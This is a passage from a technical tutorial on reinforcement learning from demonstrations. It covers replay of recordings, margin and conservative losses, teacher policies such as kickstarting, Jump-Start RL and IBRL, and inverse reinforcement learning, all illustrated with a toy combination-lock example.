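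In a second, longer corridor, the demonstrations came from a person who drove the robot sloppily with the joystick. The robot always reached the end, but often by a roundabout route. The learned policy again matched the best human driving, and it improved faster during the first phase than it had with the program's demonstrations. Smart and Kaelbling think this is because human driving is more varied.

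To estimate how much time the demonstrations had saved, the researchers simulated a robot that turned at random in a 10-metre corridor. Even with the most favourable limit on its turning speed, the simulated robot took slightly more than two hours to reach the reward for the first time, whereas the real robot had completed all its training in about two hours. They acknowledge that a less naive way of exploring would have narrowed the gap.

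The saving was larger on an open floor, where no walls guided the robot to the goal. The real robot had to reach a point about three metres away without hitting an obstacle, and it needed 15 joystick runs before it could do this on its own. In a simulation without any obstacles, a robot that turned at random reached the goal in only 18.7% of runs, even though it started three metres away, facing straight at the goal, and each run lasted up to a week of simulated time. The successful runs took six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery lasted.

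Smart writes that the supplied controller "can be arbitrarily bad and still be useful". It can indeed drive badly, but it must encounter some reward. If the only reward comes from opening a lock, a recording of someone who never opens it leaves every Q-value at zero.

A head start also does not necessarily lead to a better final result. Smart tested the method on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first reverse up the opposite slope. A learner given human demonstrations did significantly better than one without them until about the 300th training run, but by the 500th the other had caught up. Chance successes were fairly common in this task because training runs started from random positions and speeds, some of which made the car almost certain to reach the top.

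### Untried actions

The lock example worked partly because the values started at zero. If they started at 1 instead, the most any run can earn, the backward pass would still give the correct button in cell 20 a value of 1 and the one in cell 19 a value of 0.9. For cell 18, the learner needs the best value in cell 19. That value now belongs to the wrong button, which still has its starting value of 1 because the demonstrator never pressed it. The correct button in cell 18 therefore gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and so does the correct button in every earlier cell.

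In each of the first 19 cells, the learner now assigns a higher value to the wrong button (1) than to the correct one (0.9), even though the demonstration was perfect. Replaying the recording would not change these values, because they already satisfy the update for every recorded step.

This can happen without anyone choosing optimistic starting values. A neural network outputs a value for every action, including those that never occur in its data. Some of these guesses will be too high, and taking the maximum selects them. Suppose that 18 actions are all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the largest will be about 0.18 too high on average. The update passes this excess to the previous state, where another maximum can add to it. *Efficient Online Reinforcement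 Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows Q-values growing without limit in this way, as higher estimates keep raising the targets the network is trained to match.

To guard against this, Smart's program checked whether a state and action lay within the range of its data, and whether the predicted value was possible given the rewards so far. If either check failed, it used a weighted average of known values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Neural networks have no such checks built in, so researchers have had to find other remedies.

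### Pushing untried actions down

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, add a *margin loss* for each recorded step. With a_E as the demonstrator's action, it is

max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E),

where m(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only if the demonstrator's action beats every alternative by at least 0.8. If the demonstrated action has a value of 1 and another has 1.5, the loss is 1.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.3, and training pushes the two values apart.

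On the lock with optimistic starting values, the margin loss pushes each wrong button at least 0.8 below the correct one. The maximum in each cell is then the value of the correct button, so the reward passes back along the row as it should. The results for cell 1 are:

| Source of the values | Correct button | Wrong button | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.135 | 0.122 | Correct |
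| Recording, values start at 0 | 0.135 | 0 | Correct |
| Recording, values start at 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Wrong |
| Recording, values start at 1, margin loss added | 0.135 | −0.665 or lower | Correct |

The margin loss makes the value of the wrong button far too low, since pressing it in cell 1 wastes only one step. This error does no harm if the demonstrator was right. If the demonstrator consistently chose a poor action, the margin loss pushes that action's value above the values of better actions, which opposes what the agent learns from the rewards.

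Hester and colleagues first trained a network on the demonstrations alone, with the margin loss and two forms of the Q-learning update. One was the ordinary form, and the other added up ten steps of reward before using an estimated value, so that rewards affected the estimates for earlier steps sooner. Once the agent began to play, it trained on a mixture of its own steps and the demonstrations. It applied the margin loss only to the demonstrations, which it kept permanently in its *replay buffer*, the store of past steps from which it drew training batches.

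"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" tested its agent on 42 Atari games. A person had played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. Over the first million steps, the agent outscored a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent also beat an agent trained only to copy the person in 39 games, and beat the person's best run in 14. The copying agent did not match the person in any game. However, the agent trained with rewards failed to beat even the person's worst run in 13 games, so access to rewards did not guarantee that it would improve on the demonstrator.

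Demonstrations were most useful where rewards were hard to find by chance, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Road Runner*, where agents usually learn a way of scoring that is very different from human play, the learner without demonstrations caught up after 36 million steps.

Hester and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones on two games. The first filled the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start and let new steps gradually overwrite them. The second kept the demonstrations but had no margin loss. Both did much worse than the third method and Hester and colleagues' own, which also trained the network to predict the demonstrator's action.

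A *conservative penalty* works in a similar way and is common when the learner has only recordings and cannot practise. One widely used version adds this term for each recorded step:

log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_E)

The term shrinks as the recorded action's value rises above the others. It is 0.69 when both buttons in a cell have a value of 1, and falls to 0.31 if the wrong button's value drops to 0. The term equals the log loss from behaviour cloning for a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). A learner with this penalty therefore partly imitates the recorded actions, and the designer controls how much by choosing the penalty's weight.

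A conservative learner also gives a low value to good actions that the demonstrator never tried. If the untried button in cell 5 were a shortcut to cell 15, a strongly conservative learner would not discover it. This caution is sensible when the learner has only a recording, because it cannot tell a shortcut from a trap. A learner that can press the button and observe the result needs less caution.

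### Mixing demonstrations with practice

Practice corrects overestimates because the learner acts on them. On the lock with optimistic starting values, two presses of the wrong button in cell 1 lower its value from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81, below the correct button's 0.9. The optimism that ruined learning from the recording now leads the learner to try actions whose values it doesn't know. Ball and colleagues take this view, and their method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), uses no margin loss, conservative penalty or training before practice begins.

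One method draws half of every training batch from demonstrations or other earlier data, and half from the learner's own steps. Without a fixed share, a short recording is soon rarely sampled. If a 20-step demonstration sits in a buffer with 100,000 of the learner's own steps, only about one in 20 random batches of 256 steps will include a demonstration step. If half of each batch is reserved for the demonstration, every batch includes 128 demonstration steps, mostly repeats.

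RLPD also uses *layer normalisation* to limit how wrong its Q-value estimates can be. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed overall size before the last layer combines them into a Q-value. The weights of that last layer then limit how large the Q-value can be, even for an action unlike anything in the data. An untried action can still have the highest Q-value, so the learner can still choose it.

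Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on three simulated tasks for a robot hand, with rewards only for success. With only 22 human demonstrations instead of the usual 500 trajectories, it still did better than earlier methods. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the tasks. The exact share of earlier data was not critical, and one half was the best compromise. Training on earlier data alone did not work, which confirms that the method relies on practice to correct its errors. On a walking task with plenty of mediocre data, putting all the earlier data into the buffer at the start, with no fixed share, helped at first, but the learner then stopped improving.

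Later systems have kept a fixed share of recorded data in each batch. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD with half of each batch from demonstrations. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses half-and-half batches, and adds a million training updates before practice starts.

The demonstrator can be a program that would be useless as a controller. *Jacta* (Brüdigam, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that searches a simulator for a way to move an object, partly by trying random actions. Its solutions are clumsy, and all of them begin from the same starting state. When these solutions made up a quarter of the runs added to the replay buffer, the learner did better than plain reinforcement learning in all six simulated tasks. Adding a policy copied from the same demonstrations gave inconsistent results,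 and some runs made no progress, although Brüdigam and colleagues say a more sophisticated copying method might have done better.

Trial and error is a poor way to correct a value function when mistakes are dangerous. Recordings of a careful helicopter pilot contain no crashes, so the values of actions that cause crashes are guesses, and trying those actions to correct the guesses could destroy the helicopter. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add only small random changes to a safe controller's actions and return control to that controller when the learner reaches an unfamiliar state.

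### How much practice a demonstration saves

Recent experiments suggest that even one demonstration can greatly shorten the search for a first success, but that it helps less afterward. *ReSkill* (2026) gives the clearest timings, although its learner is an agent that writes and revises a robot's control program and has no Q-function. On a tower-building task, one demonstration cut the time to the first success from 3.6 hours to 0.7. But the agent took 4.5 hours in total to succeed on all eight practice layouts, compared with 4.2 hours for the faster of two attempts without a demonstration. With so few attempts at one task, the small difference at the end means little. The pattern is like that of Smart's car, where the demonstrations gave a large early lead that later disappeared.

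A method that uses one demonstration well can outperform a method that uses more. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real robot that started with one demonstration reached higher success rates than SERL did with 20, after the same training time. The new method also intervenes automatically during practice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations. *OneDemo* (2026) reports 92.7% average success on 15 simulated tasks within 200,000 steps of practice, but it runs an edited version of the demonstration as the policy instead of learning a value function from it.

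Demonstrations also take effort to make. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), a person in virtual reality had five seconds per attempt to guide a simulated robot to a goal without touching anything. Only 10 of 230 attempts were good enough to use, and collecting them took 35 minutes. Robots retrained with demonstrations succeeded in 83–100% of tests on average. This range includes robots trained with partial demonstrations, which never reached the goal but were quicker to collect. On the lock, an unfinished recording would leave every value at zero, so partial demonstrations can help only if the task gives some reward along the way or the method uses them for more than Q-updates.

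If the demonstrator is another trained agent, its training counts toward the total training needed. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) compares many ways of using demonstrations with a learner that has none, and scores them by how quickly success rises with practice. Its 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations per task came from an agent that had already trained for more than a million steps, and the score does not include those steps. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out a block-stacking task that the learner without demonstrations failed to learn in a million steps, and demonstrations could save the most training on tasks like that.

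## Starting reinforcement learning from a copied policy

A recording covers only the states that the demonstrator visited, but a policy copied from it gives an action in every state, so a reinforcement learner can consult the policy throughout training. Researchers call such a policy a *teacher*, a term that also covers hand-written controllers and agents from earlier projects. Teachers are usually imperfect, so the designer has to decide how the teacher should guide the learner and when the guidance should end.

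### Keeping the weights

The most direct method is to take the cloned network and go on training it, with the task's reward in place of the recorded actions. Many reinforcement learners use two networks for this. The *actor* π is the policy, and the *critic* Q estimates the actor's Q-function. For each step of experience, training makes two changes:

critic: move Q(s, a) towards r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

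actor: adjust π so that Q(s, π(s)) increases

Cloning provides weights for the actor but not for the critic. If the critic starts with random weights, the actor's first updates increase value estimates that are unrelated to the task. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to medium performance and then paired it with a new critic. The policy's performance fell because the early updates erased what it had learned.

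A little forgetting can make a policy fail much more often on a long task. On the lock with 20 cells, a copy that presses the correct button with probability 0.99 in each cell gets through without a mistake in 82% of runs. If bad updates lower that probability to 0.9, the figure drops to 12%, and the rewards that could correct the critic become rarer.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one update can move the policy, but this does not always prevent the drop in performance. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), agents with a copied actor and a new critic fell below the demonstrator's level on two simulated walking tasks during the first 200,000 of a million steps. Pretraining the critic as well reduced the drop in some environments.

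Starting from copied weights can also help an agent avoid mistakes. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained agents with PPO to play the table game Klask, with a reward only for goals. Agents that started from a clone lost their own peg in their goal in 13% of games, compared with 34% for agents that started from random weights. They scored only slightly more goals, 0.138 per game compared with 0.123.

The obvious remedy for an untrained critic is to train it before the actor starts to change. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a warm-up in which the copied policy first collects a larger batch of new experience. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses only 0.5% of the training steps for the warm-up. Letting the new critic influence the actor during that time generally led to better later results than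 having the actor ignore it.

In *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (2026), training on reward made a robot arm less reliable at settling at its goal, despite a warm-up. The score per run rose from −594 to −51, but the arm settled in only 14–15% of runs. Three other attempts to improve the copied policy, all without reward training, had success rates of 93–94%. Reward training failed partly because the critic never became accurate enough, and partly because the reward scored each step by how well the arm was doing at that moment, so the arm could score well by hovering near the goal. The copied policy had learned to settle by imitating the demonstrator, so this behavior had not needed to be written into a reward.

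### A penalty for leaving the teacher

While the critic is unreliable, a penalty can hold the actor close to the teacher. In *kickstarting*, which Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the learner minimises

L_RL + λ · H, where H = −Σ_a π_T(a | s) log π(a | s).

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and π_T is the teacher. H is the log loss from behaviour cloning, with the teacher's action probabilities in place of a recorded action. The learner chooses every action itself, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the states the learner reaches, much as in DAgger. The weight λ then falls towards zero.

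The penalty's weight, λ, has to fall during training because a permanent penalty would preserve the teacher's mistakes. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward 1 higher than the other, and the teacher presses the better one only 10% of the time. The policy that minimises the combined loss presses it 11% of the time if λ is 10, 32% if λ is 1 and 91% if λ is 0.1.

Schmitt and colleagues set the schedule automatically by training a population of agents in parallel. Each agent periodically compared itself with another and, if the other was clearly better, copied its weights and settings, including λ. Random changes to the settings kept the search going. They tested this on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, with scores scaled so that 100 is human performance. A large network with a small network as its teacher reached a score of 30 almost seven times faster than it did alone, and a score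 of 50 about one and a half times faster. These speedups don't count the ten billion frames used to train the teacher. By the learner's two billionth frame, λ was close to zero. The learner finished at 56.9, compared with its teacher's 39.7.

*SymVD* (2026) compared a constant weight with an adaptive one and found that the constant weight could make learning level off when the teacher was poor. Even with the adaptive weight, a teacher with a 40% success rate on a block-stacking task was too weak to learn from, and the experimenters had to replace it with one that succeeded more than 62% of the time.

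A designer can also weight each of the teacher's actions by its *advantage*, the critic's estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average. *AWLS* (2026) applied such weights to demonstrations for four robot-hand tasks and raised average success from 55.2% to 62.2%. Shuffling the weights among the actions removed the gain, so it must have come from the critic's estimates for particular actions. The critic needs training before these estimates become useful. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) notes that its critic may be unable to distinguish good advice from bad before the first success, and the method then amounts to ordinary cloning. For the same reason, *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which trains a two-armed robot, leaves the critic's scores out of the weights until the critic has trained for a while.

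Cloning during reinforcement learning becomes harmful if the original demonstrations are no longer available. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studied learners that kept the cloning loss but could apply it only to their own new experience. The policy was copying itself, and it gradually lost the variety of behaviour it had learned from the demonstrations. This gave the critic less varied data, and the critic also deteriorated. Stopping the cloning avoided this collapse.

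### Letting the teacher act first

In Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (Uchendu et al.), the teacher controls the first h steps of each run and the learner controls the rest. At first, h is the length of the whole run. Whenever the two together perform well enough, h decreases, until the learner acts alone.

On the lock, the teacher would take the agent to cell 20 and leave only the last button to the learner. If a run ends at the first wrong press, a learner that guesses needs two runs on average to find that button. The handover then moves back to cell 19, and so on. Learning all 20 cells takes 40 runs on average, or at most 800 presses, compared with two million for random play.

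This works only if the teacher gets to the right places. Write d\*(s, h) for the probability that an optimal policy is in state s at step h, and d_T(s, h) for the teacher's. Uchendu and colleagues assume

d\*(s, h) / d_T(s, h) ≤ C for every state and step,

and prove a limit on the learner's shortfall that is proportional to C. A teacher that presses the correct button 90% of the time reaches cell 20 without a mistake in 13.5% of runs, so C is 7.4. For a teacher that tosses a coin, C is 524,288 and the guarantee is worthless. The condition says nothing about actions, so a teacher that always reached cell 20 and then pressed the wrong button would still satisfy it with C = 1.

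Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, let teacher and learner alternate within a run, in blocks of 100 steps. A random draw decides who controls each block, and training adjusts the teacher's share of the blocks in proportion to

(average advantage of the teacher's blocks) − (average advantage of the learner's blocks) − price.

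The method penalizes use of the teacher because the advantages cancel once the learner has caught up, and the teacher's share of actions would otherwise stop changing. Without the penalty, the teacher was still acting at the end of training on 13 of 25 control tasks, and performance stayed at the teacher's level.

They compared the main ways of using a teacher on 34 simulated tasks, all with PPO as the learner. The middle column gives the median number of steps needed to reach 75% of the best final result on a task.

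| Method | Millions of steps | Average final result (1 = best method on the task) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 5.1 | 0.958 |
| Jump-Start RL | 5.8 | 0.889 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Kickstarting | 10.1 | 0.789 |
| PPO without a teacher | 11.9 | 0.665 |

Every method that used a teacher did better on average than training without one. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because Affinita and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and had to adapt Jump-Start RL to PPO. On a set of grid puzzles, cloning followed by PPO was the fastest method when the cloning data covered most of the states, but its performance collapsed on some of the largest puzzles.

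### Correcting the teacher's action

If a robot arm always reaches two centimetres too far to the left, learning the whole movement again is wasteful. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) adds a learned correction f to the output of a fixed controller, so that the robot executes

a = π_T(s) + f(s).

Reinforcement learning trains only f. If f starts near zero, the robot behaves like the original controller from the first run. The method doesn't need access to the controller's internal workings, so it suits hand-written programs and planners. Silver, Allen and colleagues tested it in *Residual Policy Learning* (2018) on six simulated tasks with problems such as noisy sensors and badly calibrated controllers. It consistently improved on the original controllers, and it solved long tasks with rare rewards on which reinforcement learning alone failed.

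Later versions also correct cloned policies, as *Res-HIL* (2026) describes. One of them, Policy Decorator, limits the size of the correction, which prevents wild exploration but also rules out any solution that differs a lot from the teacher's. The teacher also has to remain part of the finished system. This method doesn't work for the lock, because the only actions are A and B and a correction can't be added to either.

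Some controllers are reliable only near a particular operating point. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023) considers a teacher with a known confidence level for each state. Switching to the teacher wherever confidence is high gives a safe start, but the learner can never improve on a bad action in those states. The paper's method therefore lets the learner perturb the teacher's action.

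### Letting the Q-function choose

In Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL), the copied policy is a separate network that never changes. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, train it on the demonstrations, put the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and start a new actor and critic. In every state, the copy proposes an action a_IL and the actor proposes a_RL. The agent executes whichever has the higher Q-value, and the critic's update assumes that it will do the same in the next state:

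Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max[ Q(s′, a′_IL), Q(s′, a′_RL) ]

The change to the update matters most while the actor is bad. Suppose the critic values the copy's next action at 0.8 and the actor's at 0.1, with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward. An ordinary update assumes the agent will take the actor's action next, so it gives the current action a value of 0.099. IBRL uses the copy's action instead and gives it 0.792. IBRL doesn't need a penalty weight or a schedule, because the copy loses influence as the critic comes to score the actor's actions higher than the copy's.

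Under this rule, if the best action starts with a lower estimated value than the copied one, the agent may never try it and so never correct the estimate. Hu and colleagues also describe a soft version that picks an action with probability proportional to exp(10Q), so it still picks the action with the lower estimate 27% of the time when the two differ by 0.1. The soft version did better when the networks received exact positions as input, but the plain maximum was enough with camera images.

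"Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning" compared its method, IBRL, with RLPD, which draws half of each training batch from demonstrations, and with a cloned actor trained under a cloning penalty that shrinks over time. IBRL and the penalty method both solved all four easy simulated tasks within 40,000 steps, given three scripted demonstrations per task. The hardest simulated task was to fit a square nut onto a peg, with 50 human demonstrations. Working from camera images, only IBRL solved it within 500,000 steps, while the other two methods stayed below 60% success.

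Some of this advantage came from *actor dropout*, which switches off a random half of the actor's units at each training step. It also helped the penalty method, but IBRL still performed better. Removing the copied policy's proposed actions from the critic's update hurt performance more than no longer executing them. Using separate networks also helped, because a deep image network worked best for copying and a shallow one worked best for learning from reward.

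Hu and colleagues then trained real robot arms on three tasks, with a reward only for success, and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

- **Lifting a foam block** (10 demonstrations, 8,000 steps of practice). When the block lay at the edge of the camera's view, where no demonstration had started, the copied policy never succeeded and IBRL succeeded in 95% of attempts.
- **Opening a drawer** (30 demonstrations). IBRL succeeded every time after 10,000 steps, when neither rival exceeded 15%. After 16,000 steps it scored 95%.
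- **Hanging a cloth on a hook** (30 demonstrations, 30,000 steps, about two hours). IBRL reached 85%. The copied policy managed 65%, and the two rival learners 15% and 35%.

On the cloth task, IBRL succeeded 17 times and the copied policy 13 times, a difference that could easily be chance. IBRL's lead over the other two learners is much harder to explain by chance, because after two hours of practice they still did worse than the copied policy, which had no practice.

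### Whether the teacher limits the result

Go seems to show that demonstrations hold a learner back. DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a network trained to predict human moves, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, with only the rules. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee, as David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

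DeepMind had also changed the network and the search method, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. The same paper makes a closer comparison between AlphaGo Zero and a network of the same design trained only to predict human moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, so copying alone limited how strong the network could become. This comparison did not test whether self-play that started from the human moves would have ended up weaker than self-play from nothing.

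Go is also unusually well suited to learning without a teacher. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce a useful reward, and in self-play the opponent is never far too strong. Games can also be played quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days of training, while a robot that made one attempt per minute would need more than nine years to make as many attempts.

Affinita and colleagues built a task with none of these advantages. An agent has to cross a frozen lake in which a third of the cells are holes, and 30% of its moves slip sideways. The only reward is on the far side. PPO without a teacher never left the start. The teacher was a planner that followed the shortest path and ignored the slipping, so it always fell into a hole. A learner that shared control with this teacher still reached the goal in 98.5% of runs, because the teacher's route led in the right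 direction and the learner learned where to leave it. With the same teacher, Jump-Start RL succeeded in 28% of runs, kickstarting in 4%, and cloning followed by PPO in none.

A teacher is therefore most useful when random exploration would rarely find a reward, or when each attempt takes a lot of time or money. It can be bad at the task as long as it visits useful states. Whether it limits the final result depends mainly on how closely the learner must keep following it. A permanent penalty for departing from the teacher's actions, or a small cap on corrections to them, can keep the learner near the teacher's level for good, whereas a learner that is eventually freed from such constraints can outperform a bad teacher. Even then, starting from the teacher may lead the learner to practise one kind of solution and miss a better one that the teacher never used.

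### Fine-tuning robot policies in 2026

Many current robot policies, like Diffusion Policy, refine random noise into an action over several steps. They copy varied demonstrations well, but they are awkward to train on reward because the probability of an action has no simple formula. Some methods apply reward-based updates to the refining steps. Others don't update the network on reward, and instead learn which starting noise to give it (DSRL) or how to edit its actions (EXPO).

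*QF3* (2026) found that DSRL and EXPO struggled to improve performance on long tasks. The QF3 method changes the policy's own weights, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. On a task with a dish rack, the original policy usually grasped the first plate three times, passing it from hand to hand. After training, the robot handed the plate over once, which the original policy had done only occasionally. The share of placed plates that fell out of the rack dropped from 21% to 8%.

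*Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Q-Planning*, which leaves a large copied policy unchanged and trains only a Q-function. The policy generates 32 or 64 short action sequences, the Q-function scores them, and the robot executes their average, with sequence i weighted in proportion to exp(Qᵢ). Since the Q-values lie between 0 and 1, the best sequence gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. After each round of practice, the Q-function trains on all the attempts, including the failures, which imitation learning has to discard.

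A test of the method on a real two-armed robot used 100 demonstrations per task, followed by five rounds of 20 attempts. A person judged whether each attempt succeeded.

| Method | Stacking cups | Putting a card into a wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40% | 25% |
| Copied policy, retrained on its own successes | 55% | 30% |
| Q-Planning before practice | 65% | 40% |
| Q-Planning after five rounds | 90% | 80% |

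On a simulated set of ten long tasks, ten rounds of Q-Planning raised success from 93% to 99%. In the same test, DSRL's success rate swung between 69% and 91%, and IBRL's collapsed. IBRL's actor has to learn from scratch, which Giridhar and colleagues consider a poor fit for policies with billions of parameters. Q-Planning is also limited, because it can only choose among actions that the copied policy proposes, so practice cannot help if that policy never produces a successful sequence.

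Other systems do update the copied policy, and most improve. *PIVOT* (2026) trained a humanoid to help carry a load through narrow spaces. Its policy succeeded in 78.4% of runs after copying a simulated teacher, and in 91.5% after further demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Collision-free runs rose from 62.0% to 83.6%, and reinforcement learning contributed the most to that rise. In *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), a vision-language model controls a simulated robot by calling on perception tools and motion planners. Copying a teacher raised its success rate from 20.0% to 31.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 44.0%.

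An average can hide losses on particular tasks. The RoboHarness-RL model stacked three blocks in two of five trials after copying, but in none after reinforcement learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that training on reward can erode what a large model learned earlier, and that penalties for drifting limit this but don't rule it out. Only testing the old skills directly can show whether the model still has them.

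## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Reinforcement learning can improve on a copied policy only if somebody supplies a reward, and for many tasks the reward is hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng say that although they can both drive, they could not confidently state the weights of these factors. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from examples of driving.

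Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a task's states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, but not its reward, and with either the demonstrator's whole policy or some of its trajectories. It then looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour. The earliest methods look for a reward under which the behaviour is optimal. Most later ones look for a reward that makes the behaviour probable, which allows for mistakes by the demonstrator.

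### Rewards that make a policy optimal

For the case where the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which that policy is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) set out the derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*.

Number the actions separately in each state, so that the demonstrator always takes action a₁. On the lock, a₁ then means "press the correct button", whether that is A or B. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action a. The value of a state under the demonstrator's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

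V = R + γ P_a₁ V, so V = (I − γ P_a₁)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a better next state. That means P_a₁ V ≥ P_a V in every state, and substituting for V gives

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γ P_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The dynamics and the policy fix both matrices, so this is just a set of linear inequalities in R.

A lock with two cells is small enough to write them out. Add a third state, "open", where the agent stays for good, and call the three rewards R₁, R₂ and R_open. With γ = 0.9 the conditions are

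cell 1: 0.1 R₂ + 0.9 R_open − R₁ ≥ 0

cell 2: 1.9 R_open − 0.9 R₂ − R₁ ≥ 0

A reward of 1 for the open state and 0 everywhere else satisfies both conditions. A reward of 1 for cell 2 alone fails the second, because an agent with that reward would keep returning to cell 1 to enter cell 2 again. But any constant reward, including zero everywhere, also satisfies both conditions. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so it fits any other behaviour equally well.

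Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. The demonstrator's action should beat the next best one by a wide margin, and the reward should be zero in most states. Their linear programme maximises

Σ_s min over a ≠ a₁ of [ (P_a₁(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γ P_a₁)⁻¹ R ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to a cap on the size of each reward. Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and λ sets how heavily the programme penalises non-zero rewards. Without the cap, multiplying R by a large number could widen the margins without limit.

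On the small lock, with a cap of 1, the solution depends on λ as follows:

| λ | R₁ | R₂ | R_open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ between 2 and 2.8, the programme returns the lock's true reward. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the λ above which the solution is all zeros, and recommend a value just below it. On a 16-by-16 grid where 10% of moves went in a random direction, their program took 1.65 seconds. The optimal policy for the inferred reward matched the true policy in 94% of states, and the inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true reward (1 would mean they were proportional).

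That is a good result, but it depends on the two preferences, and neither is evidence about the demonstrator. The lock's true reward is sparse. If each cell had carried a small bonus instead, the demonstrator would have pressed the same buttons and the programme would have given the same answer.

The calculation also assumes that the dynamics are known. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the learner must estimate them. If no reward makes the demonstrator's policy strictly best, the slightest estimation error can leave zero as the only solution. They prove that if some reward makes the policy strictly best by a margin of at least β, a modified programme finds a reward that works for the true dynamics. The number of samples it needs grows as n² log(nk)/β² for n states and k actions.

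A more common difficulty is a demonstrator who isn't optimal. In one recording of the 20-cell lock, the demonstrator pressed the wrong button once in cell 13. For both buttons to be optimal there, starting again from cell 1 must be worth exactly as much as going on to cell 14, and a reward given only for opening the lock can't make them equal. Zhu and colleagues warn that behaviour strongly inconsistent with optimality tends to drive the solution to zero. Their example is a game in which a snake chases food that keeps reappearing in new places. The snake may cross the same square in different directions, so they split the recording each time it eats and infer a separate reward for each part.

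### Matching the demonstrator's features

Most tasks have too many states to give each its own reward, and most recordings show only part of the demonstrator's policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, therefore represents the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, such as a car's speed or lane. It compares the estimated value of the demonstrator's policy with the values of a growing set of other policies, and searches for weights under which the demonstrator's policy has a higher value than the others. Abbeel and Ng developed this idea into a method with guarantees.

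They assume a reward of the form R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k features between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t) ], so the value of π is w · μ(π).

Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore worth the same, whatever the weights. If they differ slightly, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in value:

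|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

where μ_E belongs to the demonstrator, the bars denote ordinary length, and ε is the distance between the two lists. The length of w is at most 1, because the absolute weights add up to at most 1. A learner that gets within ε of the demonstrator's features thus loses at most ε in value under the demonstrator's true reward, even though it never finds out what that reward is.

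To get that close, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and training a policy on it:

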